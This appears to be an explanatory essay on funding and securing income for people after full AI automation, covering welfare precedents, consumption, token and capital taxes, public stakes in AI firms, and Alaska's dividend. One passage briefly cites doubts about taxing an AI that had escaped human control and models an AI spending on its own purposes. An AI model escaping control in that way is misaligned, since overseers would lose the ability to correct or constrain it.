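Bruenig makes a good case that support would be affordable and simple to administer. He is less persuasive about whether anyone would choose to pay for it, which Thomason himself calls "another matter entirely". In a poll Bruenig cites, 54 per cent of Americans favoured creating well-paid jobs in response to AI unemployment, and only 17 per cent favoured direct income support.

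Pensioners may receive much of today's support because they vote and because workers expect to grow old too. Without pensions, many workers would also have to support their parents themselves. If these are the real reasons, we may learn little from the welfare state about how people would fare once nobody needed them.

Children are a useful test of whether support lasts for people who can't vote, although their parents can. In the second half of 2021, the American government sent most families up to $300 a month for each child under six and $250 for each older one. Child poverty, measured after taxes and benefits, fell to 5.2 per cent that year. Congress then let the payments lapse, and the rate rose to 12.4 per cent in 2022, partly because pandemic relief cheques had ended too. Congress has never dropped old-age pensions like this. The comparison isn't quite fair, because pensions have had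 since the 1930s to build support, but it suggests that people who can vote are more likely to keep their benefits than people who depend on others' affection.

The treatment of people with severe lifelong disabilities shows how a society supports those with the least economic usefulness. Supplemental Security Income, the federal programme for disabled and elderly Americans with very little money, paid a single person up to $967 a month in 2025, about three quarters of the official poverty guideline. The government supports people who have never worked and never will, but it leaves many of them poor. Even this support could be self-interested, since any parent might have a severely disabled child.

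Foreign aid is a stricter test of generosity than domestic welfare, because taxpayers don't expect to need it themselves. Rich donor countries spent 0.33 per cent of their national income on official aid in 2024, whereas their public social spending at home averages around a fifth of GDP. The aid saves many lives and shows that altruism is real, but the budget for it tends to be small when the recipients have no vote and no claim as fellow citizens.

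The worst example is the Nazi dictatorship, which murdered about 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers in 1940 and 1941, after years of propaganda about the cost of keeping them alive. Hitler stopped the gassings in August 1941 after relatives and clergy had protested, but medical staff went on killing patients by other means. The victims had no leverage of their own, so they depended on people who still had some, and those people's protests protected them only partially.

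Full automation would change the motives behind the welfare state. A worker who pays for pensions expects to draw one later, but a robot owner with an income of hundreds of millions would never expect to need a basic income. However, people without jobs would be a huge majority of voters. The treatment of pensioners is therefore decent evidence of how a working democracy would treat people without jobs, but not of how the owners would treat them if voters lost control.

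### Losing an income and losing an occupation

Even permanent support might leave people unhappy if they needed the routine, company and purpose that a job provides. According to Harvard's Ash Center, the policy analyst Oren Cass argues that a safety net can't replace decently paid jobs, and would rather the government topped up low wages. If people became economically redundant, the top-up would have to provide most of their income, and the government would in effect be paying them to stay occupied.

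*Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, is the classic study of life without work. It describes an Austrian village whose textile mill closed in 1929 and 1930, leaving about three quarters of its 478 families with nobody in work. The researchers spent the winter of 1931–32 there. They kept a file on every family, collected diaries of how people spent their day, and timed villagers walking down the main street.

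People with unlimited free time did less than before. They borrowed about half as many library books as in 1929, although the library had stopped charging. Of 68 men the researchers watched on the street, 39 stopped three or more times, while only 3 of 32 women did. The women had lost their wages, but running their households still gave their days a structure that the men's no longer had.

Poverty was also part of the problem. The researchers studied a hundred families closely and classed 16 as unbroken, 48 as resigned, 11 as in despair and 25 as apathetic. Average monthly income per adult was 34 schillings in the unbroken families, 30 in the resigned, 25 in those in despair and 19 in the apathetic. Benefits were low and ran out, and people could lose them for taking casual work. Marienthal therefore shows how badly people can fare when they lose income and occupation together, but not how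 they would have fared on full pay.

A recent American trial raised people's income without changing their access to work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt and others, reports the results. OpenResearch, a research group that Sam Altman helped to fund, randomly chose 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. All were between 21 and 40 when they joined.

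The people who received the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their employment rate was 2 percentage points lower. Their annual income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. A companion study found that their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these gains had faded by the second.

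The great majority kept working, so the trial is evidence against the fear that cash alone would make people idle. It is much weaker evidence about a post-work society, because the payment was too small to live on comfortably, everyone knew it would end, and participants could still look for jobs.

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), by Reshmaan Hussam and her co-authors, describes an experiment among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh that comes closer to separating the effects of work from those of income. The researchers randomly assigned 745 people to receive paid work, the same amount in cash without work, or neither. Well-being improved considerably more among those given work than among those given only cash, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. However, camp residents had very little else to do, so a person with money, friends and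 a choice of activities might miss work less.

Shame also makes unemployment worse. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed long-term unemployed Germans as they reached retirement. Their daily lives changed little, since they had no job before or after, but they became markedly more satisfied once they could call themselves pensioners. If most adults had no job, the shame might fade, and many might feel more like those pensioners than like the men of Marienthal.

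Some governments use public jobs to give people both an income and something to do. About four in five employed Kuwaitis work for the state, often in offices that could manage with fewer staff. These jobs provide colleagues and a routine, but perhaps not the feeling of being useful. People whose income was secure without such a job might get more from clubs, study, sport and caring for relatives.

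| Case | What it supports | How it differs from full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich dictatorships since about 1980 | Wealth that doesn't depend on taxing people helps rulers avoid democracy | Rulers still need human soldiers, police and technicians |
| Oman | Fear of revolt can produce welfare that lasts for decades | The rebels had a real chance of winning |
| Equatorial Guinea | A ruler can grow rich while neglecting most of the population | The ruler still relies on human guards, and the oil will run out |
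| Norway and Botswana | Elected governments can use resource wealth for the public | Both still need workers, taxpayers and officials |
| Qatar and Kuwait | Governments can support citizens whose work they hardly need, while excluding others | Citizens are few, and migrants do the work that machines would do |
| Pensioners and disabled people in democracies | Voters will support people who can't work, though not always in comfort | Workers pay much of the cost and may need the same help themselves |
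| Foreign aid | Altruism exists without votes or shared citizenship, but on a small budget | Donors are far poorer than the owners of a fully automated economy might be |
| Marienthal | Losing income and occupation together can leave a community apathetic | Benefits were low and temporary, and most people elsewhere still had jobs |
| The OpenResearch trial | Most people keep working when they receive extra cash | Jobs were available, and the payments were small and temporary |
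| The Rohingya experiment | Work can improve well-being beyond the income it brings | Refugees had few other ways to fill their time |

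## Where the money would come from

Workers pay for most of the pensions and benefits that rich countries provide today, so a government that wanted to support everyone after full automation would have to find the money elsewhere. Suppose the United States paid each of its roughly 340 million residents $12,000 a year, slightly more than it now pays disabled people who have almost no money of their own. This would cost about $4.1 trillion, or 13 per cent of the country's annual output of roughly $31 trillion. If output grew tenfold and the payment stayed the same, the cost would fall to 1.3 per cent of output.

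American taxes raise about a quarter of GDP, according to *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). The payment would therefore take about half of today's revenue. If the economy grew tenfold and the government could still collect a quarter of output, the payment would take about a twentieth of revenue.

### What could upset the calculation

Growth would help less if land and energy became more expensive, as in the invented country, but support could still be affordable. If the economy grew tenfold and the cost of living tripled, paying each person $36,000 would take about 4 per cent of output. Support would take as large a share of output as it does now only if its cost also rose tenfold.

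Rising expectations could cost more than rising prices. With output per head over $900,000, few voters would think $12,000 a decent income. If they wanted payments to keep pace with output, support would cost 13 per cent of GDP however rich the country became, though each person would then receive $120,000.

Support would be hardest to pay for during the transition, if jobs disappeared before output grew much. Suppose wages fell by half when output had risen by only a tenth. If taxes on work raise about half of American revenue, or $3.9 trillion a year, the government would lose some $1.9 trillion just as it took on $4.1 trillion of new spending. The gap would be about $6 trillion, or 18 per cent of output. Paying only those who had lost their jobs would cost less. The income of capital owners would have risen from about $12 trillion to $25 trillion, so the country could still afford to support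 everyone, but it would quickly need a way to tax those owners.

### A tax system built on wages

OECD countries, most of them rich, get on average about half of their tax revenue from labour and 30 per cent from consumption, according to an Economist article that Mint carried in July 2026. In the OECD's statistics, social security contributions and personal income tax each bring in roughly a quarter of revenue, although some of the income tax falls on dividends and rents. The United States has no national consumption tax and relies even more on labour.

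Governments could not make up for a falling labour share by raising the tax rate on wages. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that such a tax could raise, as a share of output:

*R* = *s* / (1 + *εs*)

Here *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If *ε* is 0.5 and the labour share is 60 per cent, the tax can raise at most 46 per cent of output, far more than any government needs. If the labour share falls to 1 per cent, the tax can raise at most just under 1 per cent of output, and only at a rate of 99.5 per cent. That revenue would not cover the $12,000 payment after tenfold growth.

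Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to replace taxes on work in two stages. As long as humans do most of the consuming, governments can tax consumption. If AI systems come to use most of what the economy produces, governments will have to tax AI capital.

### Taxing what people spend

Economists like consumption taxes because they don't discourage saving. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax of 25 per cent has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent tax on existing wealth. Under this tax, a family with $1 million can buy only $800,000 worth of goods at pre-tax prices. The rate is the same whenever the family spends the money, so the tax gives it no reason to spend sooner.

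Everyone who buys things bears this tax. Poor households spend a larger share of their income than rich ones, so the tax alone would take a larger share from them, but equal payments to everyone would more than reverse this. Under a 25 per cent tax, a person who buys $20,000 of goods pays $5,000 and an owner who buys $10 million pays $2.5 million, while both receive the same $12,000.

Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent to replace all its present taxes. High rates encourage people to buy on the black market or do things for themselves, such as washing up by hand instead of buying a taxed dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax some goods more heavily than others, though most economists now think varying the rates is more trouble than it is worth.

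The main weakness of a consumption tax is that it misses income people don't spend. In the invented country, each of the ten thousand owning families receives $396 million a year. If each spent $10 million and reinvested the rest, their spending would total $100 billion. Upkeep for the whole population costs $150 billion, so the government would need a 150 per cent tax on the families' spending, even though their combined income is almost $4 trillion. Their heirs might eventually spend the money and pay the tax, but that would be too late to feed people now.

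### Taxing the use of AI

A token tax is a consumption tax on AI. Irwin and colleagues want governments to add a percentage to the price of the tokens that customers buy, so a 10 per cent tax would raise 10 cents on $1 of tokens. The AI company would pay the tax to the government but would try to recover it by raising prices. Its customers would bear most of the tax unless they could switch to a cheaper model, in which case the company's shareholders would bear more of it.

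Companies might under-report their sales, so Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud providers that run the models check the number of tokens. A provider that couldn't verify the number from outside would charge a standard amount based on average use. If that failed too, auditors would look inside the system. However, a single rate per token would be unfair, because different models break the same sentence into different numbers of tokens and some languages need more tokens than others. It would also be hard to tax people who run a model on their own computers.

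Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use in production, as would Korinek and Lockwood, because taxing it would discourage investment. But those uses threaten the most jobs, and a bank that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no token tax. If Americans spent $200 billion a year on AI for their own use (an invented figure), a 10 per cent tax would raise about $59 per person. Taxing businesses too would raise more money. It would also slow automation, which some supporters of these taxes would welcome.

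In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced a bill to tax AI companies on token use, at a rate that would rise with unemployment. The money would pay for work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The variable rate is sensible because the tax would stay low if AI destroyed few jobs.

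Senator Mark Kelly's bill followed in September. According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, it would tax AI use, digital advertising revenue at 5 per cent and excess profits at 50 per cent, and create a fund that could pay to retrain displaced workers. Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren favours taxing data centres' energy and water use. Congress had passed none of these taxes by mid-October.

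### Taxing capital and rents

If owners reinvest most of their income, a government has to tax what they own or earn. Economists distinguish between the normal return on capital, which investors need to invest at all, and rents, which are anything above that. Suppose investors will build a data centre only if it earns 5 per cent a year. One that earns 15 per cent because it has the only spare grid connection in the region receives 10 percentage points of rent. The government could take nearly all of that rent and the owner would still build, but if it taxed the first 5 per cent, some data centres would not be built.

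Owners bear all of a tax on rents. Workers today bear part of a tax on normal returns, because the tax reduces investment, which means less equipment and lower wages. After full automation, there would be few wages to reduce, and the burden would be slower growth.

Rents are hard to identify because a high return may be compensation for risk. A start-up that earns 50 per cent a year may have had only a one in ten chance of surviving, and nobody would have backed it without the hope of such a return. Land and minerals are easier to tax, since nobody can produce less land or move it abroad. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts natural resources at no more than about 5 per cent of world income and concludes that taxing them could not limit inequality. But such a tax might pay for a minimum income. If natural resources still earned 5 per cent of American income after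 tenfold growth, taxing that share at about a quarter would cover $12,000 a year for everyone.

For the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI system that owns all the capital and spends part of its output on its own purposes. The government cannot tax that part, but it takes a fixed share of the rest each year, much as a forester decides how much timber to cut. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 per cent.

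The rate is so low because it lets the taxed capital keep growing. Suppose $100 trillion of capital would grow by 20 per cent a year without the tax. A 4 per cent tax raises $4.8 trillion in the first year and leaves $115.2 trillion, so both the capital and the payments keep growing. A 20 per cent tax raises $24 trillion in the first year but leaves only $96 trillion, so the payments shrink every year. Within a decade, the lower tax raises more per year. If people are less willing to wait for larger payments, the best rate in this example rises to about 11 per cent.

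The economist Matthew Weinzierl is less worried about the first stage and more sceptical about the second. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he points out that most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, whatever the theory recommends. He thinks such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, and that this may matter more than the investment they discourage, especially if there is abundance. But he doubts that taxation would mean much if AI had escaped human control, since it is unclear why such an AI would let anyone tax it.

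### Why inequality could grow without limit

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns, unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think his argument is wrong about the past but would hold after full automation.

Trammell and Patel argue that the accumulation of capital has until now corrected itself. A workshop with ten workers gains a lot from its first ten hammers and hardly anything from its thirtieth. As owners bought more equipment, each piece earned less, while the workers needed to operate it earned more. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies that found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. Robots that need no workers would end this correction. The millionth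 robot could still earn a good return, which the owner could use to buy another.

Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. For American incomes before redistribution it is 0.42, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return after full automation, the coefficient might settle at around 0.95.

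Wealth inequality would keep rising if the rich saved a larger share of their income than others. Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year, and one family reinvests nine tenths of its income while another reinvests half. Their wealth would grow by 18 and 10 per cent a year respectively, so the ratio between their fortunes would double about every ten years. If the first family started out 100 times richer, it would be more than 100,000 times richer after a century. The rich may also earn higher returns, because only large investors can buy into many of the fastest-growing private companies. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

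Extreme inequality would not by itself make anyone poor. In this example, the second family's wealth grows almost 14,000-fold over the century. People who start with no wealth are the ones at risk, because they have nothing to reinvest and no wages to save.

Trammell and Patel want a high, progressive tax on capital, especially on large inheritances. People seem to care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they will spend themselves, so an inheritance tax probably discourages saving less than other taxes on capital do. Trammell and Patel admit that taxing capital would do more damage in an automated economy than it does today, because saving would drive growth. They accept the damage because they want ownership itself, and the power that comes with it, to remain widespread.

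Many economists would object that a consumption tax could raise the money at lower economic cost. In Korinek and Lockwood's basic model, a government can replace any tax on the normal return to capital with a higher consumption tax without making anyone worse off. Their proof assumes, among other things, that people can borrow freely. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone would be efficient in a simple model of an automated economy, but they say it would still let a few people end up owning everything. The better tax therefore depends on whether the aim is to give people enough to live on or to prevent a few from owning the economy.

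Other objections concern the forecast. Imas thinks human services may keep the labour share well above zero. The Economist argues that ownership is broader than it looks, because workers hold shares through pension and index funds, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public. But broad ownership helps little if most holdings are tiny. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that the essay assumes humans will keep owning the capital and property rights will last. He considers both assumptions far from safe.

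### Why one country may not be able to tax capital alone

Investors can move their money more easily than workers can move their homes. They can let old machines wear out and build the replacements abroad. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the investor redirects new investment to the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the first after about a decade with returns of 5 per cent a year, or after one year with returns of 100 per cent. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, since they would not need skilled workers nearby.

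Trammell and Patel therefore think a tax on capital would need international agreement, which would become harder to reach. Today's tax havens are small, so big countries can threaten them. In 2010 the United States persuaded Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 per cent levy on payments to banks that hid American customers. But a low-tax country that attracted most of the world's robots might soon be too rich and too well armed for anyone to punish.

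Recent experience with taxing multinational companies is discouraging. About 140 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent. After the United States, which has the most valuable AI companies, threatened retaliation, the other G7 members agreed in June 2025 to exempt American companies from the tax's main provisions.

### Public stakes in AI companies

A government that owned shares in AI companies could fund part of its spending from their profits, wherever the companies paid tax. Existing shareholders would bear the cost if companies had to give the government the shares, and taxpayers would if the government bought them. Korinek and Lockwood see these shares as insurance, because they should become far more valuable if AI replaces workers, just as tax revenue from wages collapses. If AI disappoints, the shares will earn little, but most people will still have jobs.

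Altman has proposed that six companies, including his own, give the American government 5 per cent of their shares. Hill and Menke value these stakes at about $800 billion in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to receive half of companies' shares. His bill would impose a special tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million in AI revenue, creating a fund worth about $7 trillion.

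The table shows how much these plans would provide if each fund spent 4 per cent of its value a year, a rate that would give it a good chance of lasting. It includes Musk's promise of one SpaceX share for each American child, which The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) values at $10.7 billion in total.

| Plan | Total value | Value per person | Yearly income per person |
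|---|---|---|---|
| One SpaceX share per child | $10.7 billion | $146 | $6 |
| Altman's 5 per cent stakes | $800 billion | $2,350 | $94 |
| Sanders's 50 per cent stakes | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |
| A fund large enough to pay $12,000 | $102 trillion | $300,000 | $12,000 |

Hill and Menke conclude that both Altman's plan and Sanders's are too small. They also object that Altman's fund would gradually run out of money, unlike Norway's, which is worth $2.2 trillion and now contributes more to the country's budget than oil does. They are right that both plans are too small for present needs, but Sanders's fund would cover the whole $12,000 if its shares became fifteen times more valuable. That is conceivable in an economy where output was ten times as large and most income went to the owners of capital.

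A government might also hold shares in the wrong companies. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who shipped goods on them, not to the railways' owners. AI developers could likewise make modest profits while the companies that use their models make much larger ones. A government could reduce this risk by holding shares in the whole stock market, as Norway's fund does worldwide.

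Critics also distrust the motives behind these offers. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that depended on their dividends would lose money whenever it restrained them. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that technology companies are too different from the industries behind funds like Norway's to serve the same purpose. Unlike an oilfield, a technology company can move abroad or quickly lose its customers to a better competitor.

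The American government has already bought about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. When TIME asked President Trump whether the government would also take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### Pledges, charity and savings

Companies could also promise money voluntarily. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies sign a binding commitment to give away part of their profits if those profits passed a very high threshold, such as 1 per cent of world output. Signing early would cost companies little, because few expect to earn that much, and it would win them goodwill. If a clause took 20 per cent of profits above that threshold, a company that earned 2 per cent of today's world output would owe about $240 billion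 a year, or $30 for each person on Earth.

No leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019, when it capped investors' profits and promised any excess to its non-profit parent. When it reorganised in October 2025, it replaced the cap with a stake of about 26 per cent for the non-profit.

Anthropic announced a pledge of its own on 18 October 2026. If its shareholders approve, it will give 5 per cent of its shares to a "public benefit fund", and the board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises 50 per cent above a baseline it has yet to announce. If each rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase in value could bring the fund to 15 per cent. Anthropic's other shareholders would bear the cost. Nobody can count on the extra shares, because the board can choose not to give them.

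Charity could pay for more than most people expect. Americans gave about $590 billion in 2024, or roughly 2 per cent of GDP, according to the annual survey *Giving USA*. If they gave the same share of an economy ten times larger, they would give about $6 trillion, enough to pay everyone $12,000 a year with a third left over. But donors decide who gets the money. Much of it now goes to churches, universities and hospitals, and only about a seventh goes to the survey's "human services" category. Large foundations might also accumulate wealth without spending much, because American law requires them to pay out only 5 per cent of their assets a year, and Trammell and Patel expect returns after full automation to be many times higher.

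People with savings could live on the returns. Earning $12,000 a year takes $300,000 of capital at a 4 per cent return, but only $60,000 at 20 per cent, so a small holding might be enough to retire on, as Barnett and colleagues claim. However, returns may not rise that far until automation is well advanced, and by then a family that had lost its wages might have sold its shares. Poorer Americans also hold much of their wealth in their homes, which save them rent but won't earn them any income from automation.

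### Countries that own little AI

Paying everyone on Earth $12,000 a year would cost about $98 trillion annually, more than 80 per cent of what the world now produces. If the world economy grew tenfold, the same payments would take about 8 per cent of output. Most people live in countries that own very little AI, and their governments could pay only if some of the growth reached those countries.

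Trammell and Patel doubt that it would. For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest, because imported machinery made their underused workers much more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, this advantage would disappear, and each country's relative income would depend mainly on how much capital it had at the start. Countries with cheap energy could do better, and American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf for that reason. But natural resources earn only a small share of world income, and foreigners own much of what poor countries have (about half in South Africa).

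Irwin and colleagues propose collecting token taxes where customers use AI, not where companies run their models, so that countries without an AI industry would get some revenue. The amounts might be small. If a country of 50 million people spent $1 billion a year on AI, a 10 per cent tax would raise $2 per person a year. Powerful countries could also block the tax. Canada cancelled its tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

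Poorer countries could buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Singapore's government already does through its investment funds, but most lack Singapore's savings. To pay each citizen $1,000 a year from a 4 per cent return, a government would need to invest $25,000 per citizen, several times the annual income per person in most poor countries.

The rest would have to come from richer countries or from the companies themselves. The Windfall Clause was meant to benefit all of humanity, and Anthropic says its fund could pay "specific populations" directly, without saying which. The American bills are mainly about American workers. Foreign aid might achieve more than any of these. If the rich donor countries became ten times richer and kept giving a third of 1 per cent of their income, as they did in 2024, aid would rise from about $210 billion a year to $2.1 trillion. Divided among the roughly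 800 million people in extreme poverty, that would be more than $2,500 each a year, or about $7 a day, well above the current poverty line of $3 a day. But several of the largest donors, including the United States, Germany and Britain, have cut their aid budgets since 2024.

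## Who could stop the payments

Unlike foreigners who depend on aid, citizens living on a basic income would have votes, but after full automation they would have little other leverage. How long their income lasted would depend on who could end it and what those people would lose by doing so.

### A promise that has to outlast the bargain

In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, rich rulers who promise money to their soldiers face a commitment problem, because they gain by breaking the promise once the war is over. Automation would create a slower version of this problem. People would bargain for support while companies still needed their labor and governments still needed their taxes. The promise would have to bind whoever held power decades later, when the public no longer had labor or taxes to withhold.

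Suppose the invented country is halfway through automation. Output has reached $2 trillion a year, the ten thousand owning families receive half of it, and they have agreed to pay $150 billion a year for everyone's upkeep. If they stopped paying, a two-month strike that halted production would cost them about $170 billion, so they keep paying. Once machines do all the work, a strike costs them nothing, and stopping the payments saves each family $15 million a year.

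That saving may not tempt anyone at first, since each family would by then receive $396 million a year. But the choice recurs every year, and a later generation of owners or ministers may be greedier, or short of money for a war. People who foresaw this would want stronger protection than a promise, such as their own property or a rule that the payments can stop only if many separate people agree.

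OpenAI's old cap on its investors' profits shows how weak a promise is when the people it benefits can't enforce it. The cap let early investors earn up to 100 times their money. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that profits above that limit might have paid for a basic income, and quotes an investor who said there was talk of removing the cap. Investors could withhold capital that OpenAI wanted, while the public had no contract and nothing to withhold. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did obtain some concessions before they let the company reorganise.

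### Income or ownership

Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that earns the money. Charity gives them none. A universal basic income gives them a little, because they can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. A public wealth fund, also called a sovereign wealth fund, makes the state a shareholder as well, so the state still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives the shares to individuals, who collect the dividends and vote at company meetings without going through the state. Under the proposal that gives people the most control, each citizen would also hold a switch that could shut down a valuable machine.

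Controlling capital is not quite the same as having a secure income. The table compares the forms of support by who could end them.

| Form of support | Who could stop it | What stopping it would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Cash that parliament votes each year | An ordinary majority, or a leader who can veto the budget | Votes at the next election |
| Cash guaranteed in the constitution | A majority large enough to amend it, or judges who reinterpret it | Votes, and often years of delay |
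| Public wealth fund | A government that spends the income on something else | Perhaps little, since nobody loses personal property |
| Individually owned shares | A government that seizes them, or the owners themselves by selling | For a government, lawsuits and the trust of other investors |
| Shares that cannot be sold | A government that seizes them or lifts the ban on sales | The same, unless the holders want to sell |
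| Free services or computing power | Whoever runs the service or the data centre | The anger of users, who may have no substitute |

A constitutional guarantee protects a basic income well against a single hostile parliament but poorly against a lasting change in who holds power. In Norway, for example, a constitutional amendment must be proposed before an election and passed by a two-thirds majority after it. If one parliament in four wanted to abolish the income and could do so alone, the income would have a 24 per cent chance of surviving five parliaments. If abolition took two hostile parliaments in a row, the chance would be 80 per cent. These figures assume that each election is independent of the last. If owners gained lasting control of the media and the parties, they would win both parliaments, and the guarantee would only delay abolition.

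Payments can also shrink without anyone voting to stop them. In 1980, Margaret Thatcher's government decided to raise Britain's basic state pension in line with prices instead of earnings, and over the next three decades the pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth. This would happen much faster under rapid growth. If output per head grew by 20 per cent a year, a payment that only kept up with prices would shrink from 13 per cent of output to about a third of 1 per cent within twenty years. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, 2026) therefore want any basic income to rise with output or capital, and they expect capital owners to lobby for a slower rise.

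Shares in the economy's capital would automatically rise in value as the economy grew. In Growiec and colleagues' model, taxing away all capital income and dividing it equally would give people the same incomes as dividing the capital itself. But under the tax, the old owners would still hold the capital, so they would have the means and the motive to hide it, move it abroad or campaign against the tax. The model also suggests that people should own computing hardware and robots as well as AI developers, because software is easy to copy on to any available machine, so in the long run nearly all income goes to the machines' owners.

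The simplest way for people to lose their shares is to sell them. In 1992 Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people who were short of money sold theirs for very little, and a small group ended up with much of Russian industry. Growiec and colleagues conclude that people must not be able to transfer their individual holdings.

A ban on sales lasts only as long as the authorities want it to. From 1887 the United States divided many Native American reservations into family plots, which the owners could not normally sell for 25 years. A 1906 law let officials lift the ban early for anyone they judged "competent", and settlers soon acquired a great deal of land. These transfers and the government's own sales of "surplus" land helped reduce Native American holdings from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934.

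Congress did better in Alaska, where in 1971 it settled Native land claims partly by giving about 80,000 people shares in new Native corporations and banning their sale for twenty years. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders voted to end it. But the original settlement gave no shares to children born after 1971, who had to inherit them or wait for a corporation to issue more. Universal basic capital would face the same problem with every new generation, so the state would have to stay involved after the first grant.

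Sometimes the owners want the ban lifted. During the pandemic, Chile's congress let people withdraw money from their pension accounts three times. The withdrawals were very popular and left millions of accounts empty. Trammell and Ho consider whether the state should instead hand out cash and let people decide how much capital to buy. They suggest three reasons not to: people used to living on wages may save too little, concentrated ownership harms everybody else, and the state may be able to invest more cheaply.

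Governments can take shares too. In 2008 Argentina took over private pension accounts worth more than $20 billion, about a month after its president announced the plan. The government promised the workers a state pension in return. It did not seize other investors' shares in the same companies. Small shareholders may therefore be safer holding ordinary shares the way the rich do, because a government would find it harder to single them out.

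Machines with off switches would give people leverage as well as income. Trammell and Ho compare switching off a machine to going on strike. They admit the idea may sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly. One angry person might cut the power to a hospital. It is also unclear why a government willing to stop the payments would leave the switches working, especially if it could disable them with a software update.

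Free services and computing power depend most directly on their provider. A tenant in free housing could at least refuse to leave, but a company could end someone's access to an AI model instantly. Altman's plan to give everyone a billion tokens a year would also let his company or another one decide what a token could buy.

Creditors could stop the payments if the government ran out of money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which income shifts from labour to capital, and finds that solvency depends on whether taxes are high enough, not on who owns the capital. If a government promises everyone an income but collects too little tax, its debt grows faster than the economy. The type of tax also affects who holds power later. Taxing wealth lowers the Gini coefficient of wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while taxing income to pay for a basic income hardly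 changes it. The income tax therefore leaves a small group rich enough to campaign against the payments.

### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid its residents from a public fund since 1982. OpenAI's proposal for a Public Wealth Fund borrows the idea, according to MPost's *AGI Is Here, And The Clock Is Ticking*. In 1976 Alaskan voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties and similar income into the Permanent Fund. The state can invest the fund's principal but cannot spend it. The amendment let the legislature decide how to use the investment earnings, and the legislature chose to give part of them to residents.

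A formula in state law sets the dividend. It adds up the fund's income over five years, takes 21 per cent of the total and allots half of that to dividends. If the fund earned $15 billion over five years and 640,000 people qualified, each would receive about $2,460.

For more than three decades, politicians hardly dared to touch this money. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 per cent of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. Then the price of oil collapsed, leaving the state with a deficit of more than $3 billion. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which was $1,022 instead of the expected $2,050 or so.

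State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula required the state to pay in full without an annual vote. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in August 2017. The state constitution generally forbids the legislature from reserving revenue in advance for a particular purpose, and the court held that the 1976 amendment made no exception for the dividend. The legislature must therefore approve the money every year, and the governor can veto it.

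A 2018 law limited what the state could take from the fund each year to about 5 per cent of its average value, but didn't say how much of that should go to dividends. Every spring since, legislators have had to divide the money between dividends and services like schools and police. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, but the legislature never agreed. Each resident's dividend was $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive, and only $1,000 in 2025, when the old formula would have produced more than $3,500.

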